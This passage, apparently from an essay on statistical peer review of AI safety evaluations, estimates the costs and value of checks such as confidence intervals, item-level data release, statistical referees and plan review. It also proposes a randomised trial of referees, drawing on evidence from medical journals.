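| New runs | Nobody knows how many answers would change in a second run | 1 hour, $70 |
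| New items | The new model may have learnt to refuse the published prompts | 20 hours, $1,020 |

The invented report is unusually frank. Its small print gives the number of checkpoints, which a reviewer would normally have to ask for.

The costs are based on $50 an hour for everyone's time. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 15-2041.00* lists the median US statistician's wage as $49.66 an hour, though a consultant would charge more. For model prices, *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 1,000, generating one more answer per prompt from each model costs about $12 for all 200 prompts, and scoring the answers with an LLM judge adds about $4.

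The times are assumptions: an hour for the developer to export the data, another hour for it to list its attempts, two minutes for a person to grade each of 100 answers (the 32 flagged ones and 68 others), and half an hour to write each of 40 new scenarios.

Agent tests can cost far more to repeat. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of one agent on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the cheapest test, ScienceAgentBench, cost an average of $13, but the team skipped one model on a web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

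New items can be expensive too. A hard cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, and the head of one testing company says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

The table leaves out retraining because the developer's claim is about one model. A claim about the training method could need far more runs than most developers can afford. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) calculates that it takes 22 training runs without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of runs fail, and 459 to show, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% fail. Five runs without a failure show, with 90% confidence, only that at most 37% fail.

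### Ranking the checks

The next table estimates the three chances for a typical comparison of two models on a few hundred prompts.

| Check | Error present | Check finds it | Finding changes the conclusion | Cost per claim overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from the printed counts | 84% | 90% | 40% | $83 |
| Pairing and clustering | 60% | 90% | 30% | $620 |
| History of attempts | 50% | 50% | 30% | $670 |
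| Human labels | 50% | 80% | 30% | $1,400 |
| Second run | 80% | 90% | 5% | $1,900 |
| New items | 30% | 50% | 40% | $17,000 |

Only the 84% figure comes directly from data. In Bean and colleagues' review, 84% of benchmark papers compared results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The share among safety reports may differ.

The 40% in the top row is roughly halfway between two imperfect proxies. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found that 6 of 38 errors (16%) in published corrections to medical trials affected the conclusions. That figure covers only errors that somebody noticed and a journal corrected. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) added intervals to 42 scores on a measure of whether a model's safety training is intact. For 26 of them (62%), the interval crossed the pass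 mark, so it was unclear whether the model passed. Each score came from only 16 pairs of prompts, and a larger test would have produced fewer unclear results.

The other 16 chances are guesses. The chance for a second run is low, at 5%, because an interval from a single run already includes the randomness of the answers.

If the guesses are right and the checks are independent, this order costs about $720 on average and the reverse order about $1,370. The first five checks cost at most $415 in total and overturn about 54% of claims. Writing new items would raise that share to 57% and cost another $1,020.

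Changing the guesses affects the rank of some checks much more than others. Calculating an interval stays first even if it changes the conclusion only 16% of the time, which would put its cost at $210 per claim overturned. Writing new items would cost $5,100 per claim overturned even if every test had leaked, so it stays last. But a developer can instead search its own refusal training data for the test prompts. If that took two hours and worked equally well, it would cost about $1,700 per claim overturned and move ahead of a second run.

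The usefulness of asking for the history of attempts depends on the developer's honesty. This check would move up to second, at $370, if developers disclosed 90% of their selection, and drop to fifth, at $3,300, if they disclosed only 10%. Human labels would be second, at $440, if judge errors affected 80% of reports and changed the conclusion in 60% of those.

For agents, how early to do repeat runs depends on the price of the test. Suppose a second run changes the conclusion half the time, because agents' results vary more. Repeating ScienceAgentBench for two agents at its average price would then cost about $210 per claim overturned, which ranks it second among the checks. At the highest GAIA price, the figure would be about $16,000.

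### Comparing the review practices

Each review practice gives access to some of these checks.

| Practice | Checks it allows | Cost per report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required statement from the developer | Printed report, history of attempts | 1 hour, $50 | Relies on honest answers |
| Automatic check | Printed report | $0.30 to $50 | Misses omissions |
| Release of item-level data | Pairing, clustering | 1 hour, $50 | May expose the prompts |
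| Statistical referee | Any for which the developer supplies material | 6 hours, $300 | Referees are scarce |
| Review of the plan | Changes to the design before testing starts | 4 hours, $200 | Developer must share the plan early |

A required statement and an automatic check work better together. In Litvak's test, the errors that every system missed were all omissions. If a form has a box for the number of checkpoints, leaving out the number produces an empty box that a script can detect. Litvak paid about $0.30 per paper for the best model and about $50 for the commercial tool Refine.ink. Refine.ink caught fewer errors overall, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did.

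Developers seem unlikely to fill in such a form voluntarily. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 public results and checked whether each gave basic settings such as the temperature. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Some developers may have published the settings somewhere the collection did not cover.

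A developer can release item-level data without exposing the prompts. A spreadsheet with a scenario number, an item number, the model, the run and the result is enough for pairing and clustering. The developer can show the text of the prompts and answers to a referee in confidence. Hugging Face also argues that sharing detailed results would save money, because different groups now pay to run the same tests on the same models.

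The $300 estimate for a statistical referee is based on *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey in which reviewers reported spending about four hours on a first review and two on a revised version. *The political economy of academic publishing* found an average of 7.35 hours per review among Austrian social scientists, which would cost about $365 at the same hourly rate, not including any review of a revised version.

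Suppose an organisation produces 200 reports a year, 20 of which support decisions to release a model. Sending all 200 to a referee would take 1,200 hours and cost about $60,000, while sending only those 20 would take 120 hours and cost $6,000. The ranking rule gives every overturned claim equal weight, but a false claim of safety does more harm if a company relies on it to release a model. Since referees are scarce, they should start with those 20 reports.

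The cheapest sensible combination for every report is a required statement, an automatic check and a spreadsheet of results, which together cost about $100 per report. For reports used to make release decisions, a referee should also review the plan and the finished report, which adds about $500.

### Why the plan should come first

A referee who reads the plan for the invented evaluation can point out that 200 prompts in 40 scenarios are too few to detect a 4-point gap with 80% power. With the clustering assumed earlier, that takes about 770 prompts in 154 scenarios. Writing the other 114 scenarios would take about 57 hours and cost $2,850. The developer could pay for them, settle for detecting a larger gap, or drop the comparison.

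After the results are in, the referee can only ask for a weaker claim or a new test. Adding prompts to the old test because the result was disappointing would give the developer another chance at a false positive. Most requests about sample size in the 2011 Spanish trial came too late for the same reason.

An early review also preserves information that the developer might not otherwise keep and that a later reviewer may be unable to reconstruct, such as the results of the other seven checkpoints and which prompts share a scenario. The plan can also reserve a random sample of answers for human grading.

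Public plans seem to be rare. Reuel and colleagues' records have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since some plans may exist that nobody linked in the records.

### How far the medical evidence applies

One reason to copy medical journals is that the errors are similar. *Common statistical and research design problems in manuscripts* reports a survey of 25 editors and statistical reviewers at leading medical journals about the problems they saw most. Their answers fell into two groups that also appear in safety reports: problems with statistics and sampling, and unclear or incomplete reporting.

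Subject experts in medicine also miss many of these errors. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study in which reviewers of randomised trial reports missed more omissions than they found. *Keep calm and carry on* notes that reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found, on average, about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors planted, depending on the paper. Experts on language models have no obvious advantage over doctors at spotting a confidence interval that ignores clustering.

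The first argument against copying the journals' statistical review is that it takes time. It often added a week or more to a decision at the journals that Hardwicke and Goodman surveyed. Some outside testers of AI models told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks for the whole evaluation. This is a good reason to review the plan early, which can be done before the final model exists.

The lack of an editor is a more serious problem. Journals have editors and still print some of the errors that referees flag. Outside testers have much less power than referees. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

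A company could let a release committee block a model until the developer addresses the referee's major objections. Hardwicke and Goodman suggest that medical journals could share a central pool of methods reviewers, funded by a standard fee. A similar pool for safety reports would make each referee less dependent on one company.

More testing may not be a better use of the $300 for a referee. Rerunning the same prompts costs far less than repeating a medical trial, about $17 in the invented report. But that report needs new scenarios, and $300 would pay for only about 12 of them. More runs also can't correct a biased judge.

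Evaluations seem to be rarely repeated by a second party, though repeating them can be cheap. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, although chance could explain some of those differences.

The medical evidence therefore applies best to expensive evaluations that developers can't easily repeat, such as long agent tests and trials with human novices. For a cheap test of refusals, software checks and published item-level data would probably reveal most of the errors a referee would find.

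### A trial that would settle it

A randomised trial could test whether statistical referees help with safety evaluations and whether an early review helps more than a late one. The organisers would recruit teams before they collected any data, with one evaluation per team so that nobody could apply a referee's advice to a report in another group. Every finished report would go to two subject reviewers, and the organisers would randomly assign each team to one of three groups:

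- a third subject reviewer for the finished report
- a statistical referee for the finished report
- a statistical referee for both the plan and the finished report.

The third subject reviewer keeps the number of reviewers equal, which Cobo and colleagues' trial did not.

The main outcome would be whether the data support the main claim in the final report. Two statisticians who didn't know which group each team was in would decide this from the item-level data and the history of attempts. A team that withdrew or weakened an unsupported claim would count as a success. A team could also succeed by claiming almost nothing, so the trial should record the width of each main interval.

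Suppose the data support the main claim in 40% of reports without a statistical referee and 60% with one. The trial would compare each referee group with the first group at the 2.5% level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.24 in the sample-size formula:

n = (2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24)/0.20² ≈ 114 reports per group

Cobo and colleagues lost 11% of their manuscripts, so the organisers should recruit about 130 teams per group, or 390 in all. If referees raised the share by only 10 points, each group would need about 465 completed reports.

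If the outcome were the score on the Spanish quality scale, 26 reports per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Cobo and colleagues found. But that scale rates the quality of reporting, not correctness, so using it would not answer the question.

Giving each of the 390 reports three reviews and two ratings, and doing 130 plan reviews, would take about 9,100 hours and cost about $455,000, assuming two hours per rating and the review times given earlier. By comparison, Hugging Face estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would cost $320,000.

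Recruiting teams may be harder than paying for the reviews. *The present and future of peer review* warns that consent is hard to get in such trials, that those who agree may not be typical, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A conference could run the trial most easily because it can require changes, but its results might not apply to companies that publish their own reports. The organisers should therefore recruit some company teams and record how often those teams publish despite a referee's objection.

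Organisers could first run a smaller study by planting errors in finished safety reports, for example by deleting an interval or hiding the number of checkpoints. They could then give the same reports to statistical referees, subject reviewers and software. The results would replace the guesses about how often each check finds an error. Only two of the 22 trials that Bruce and colleagues reviewed used manuscripts with planted errors.
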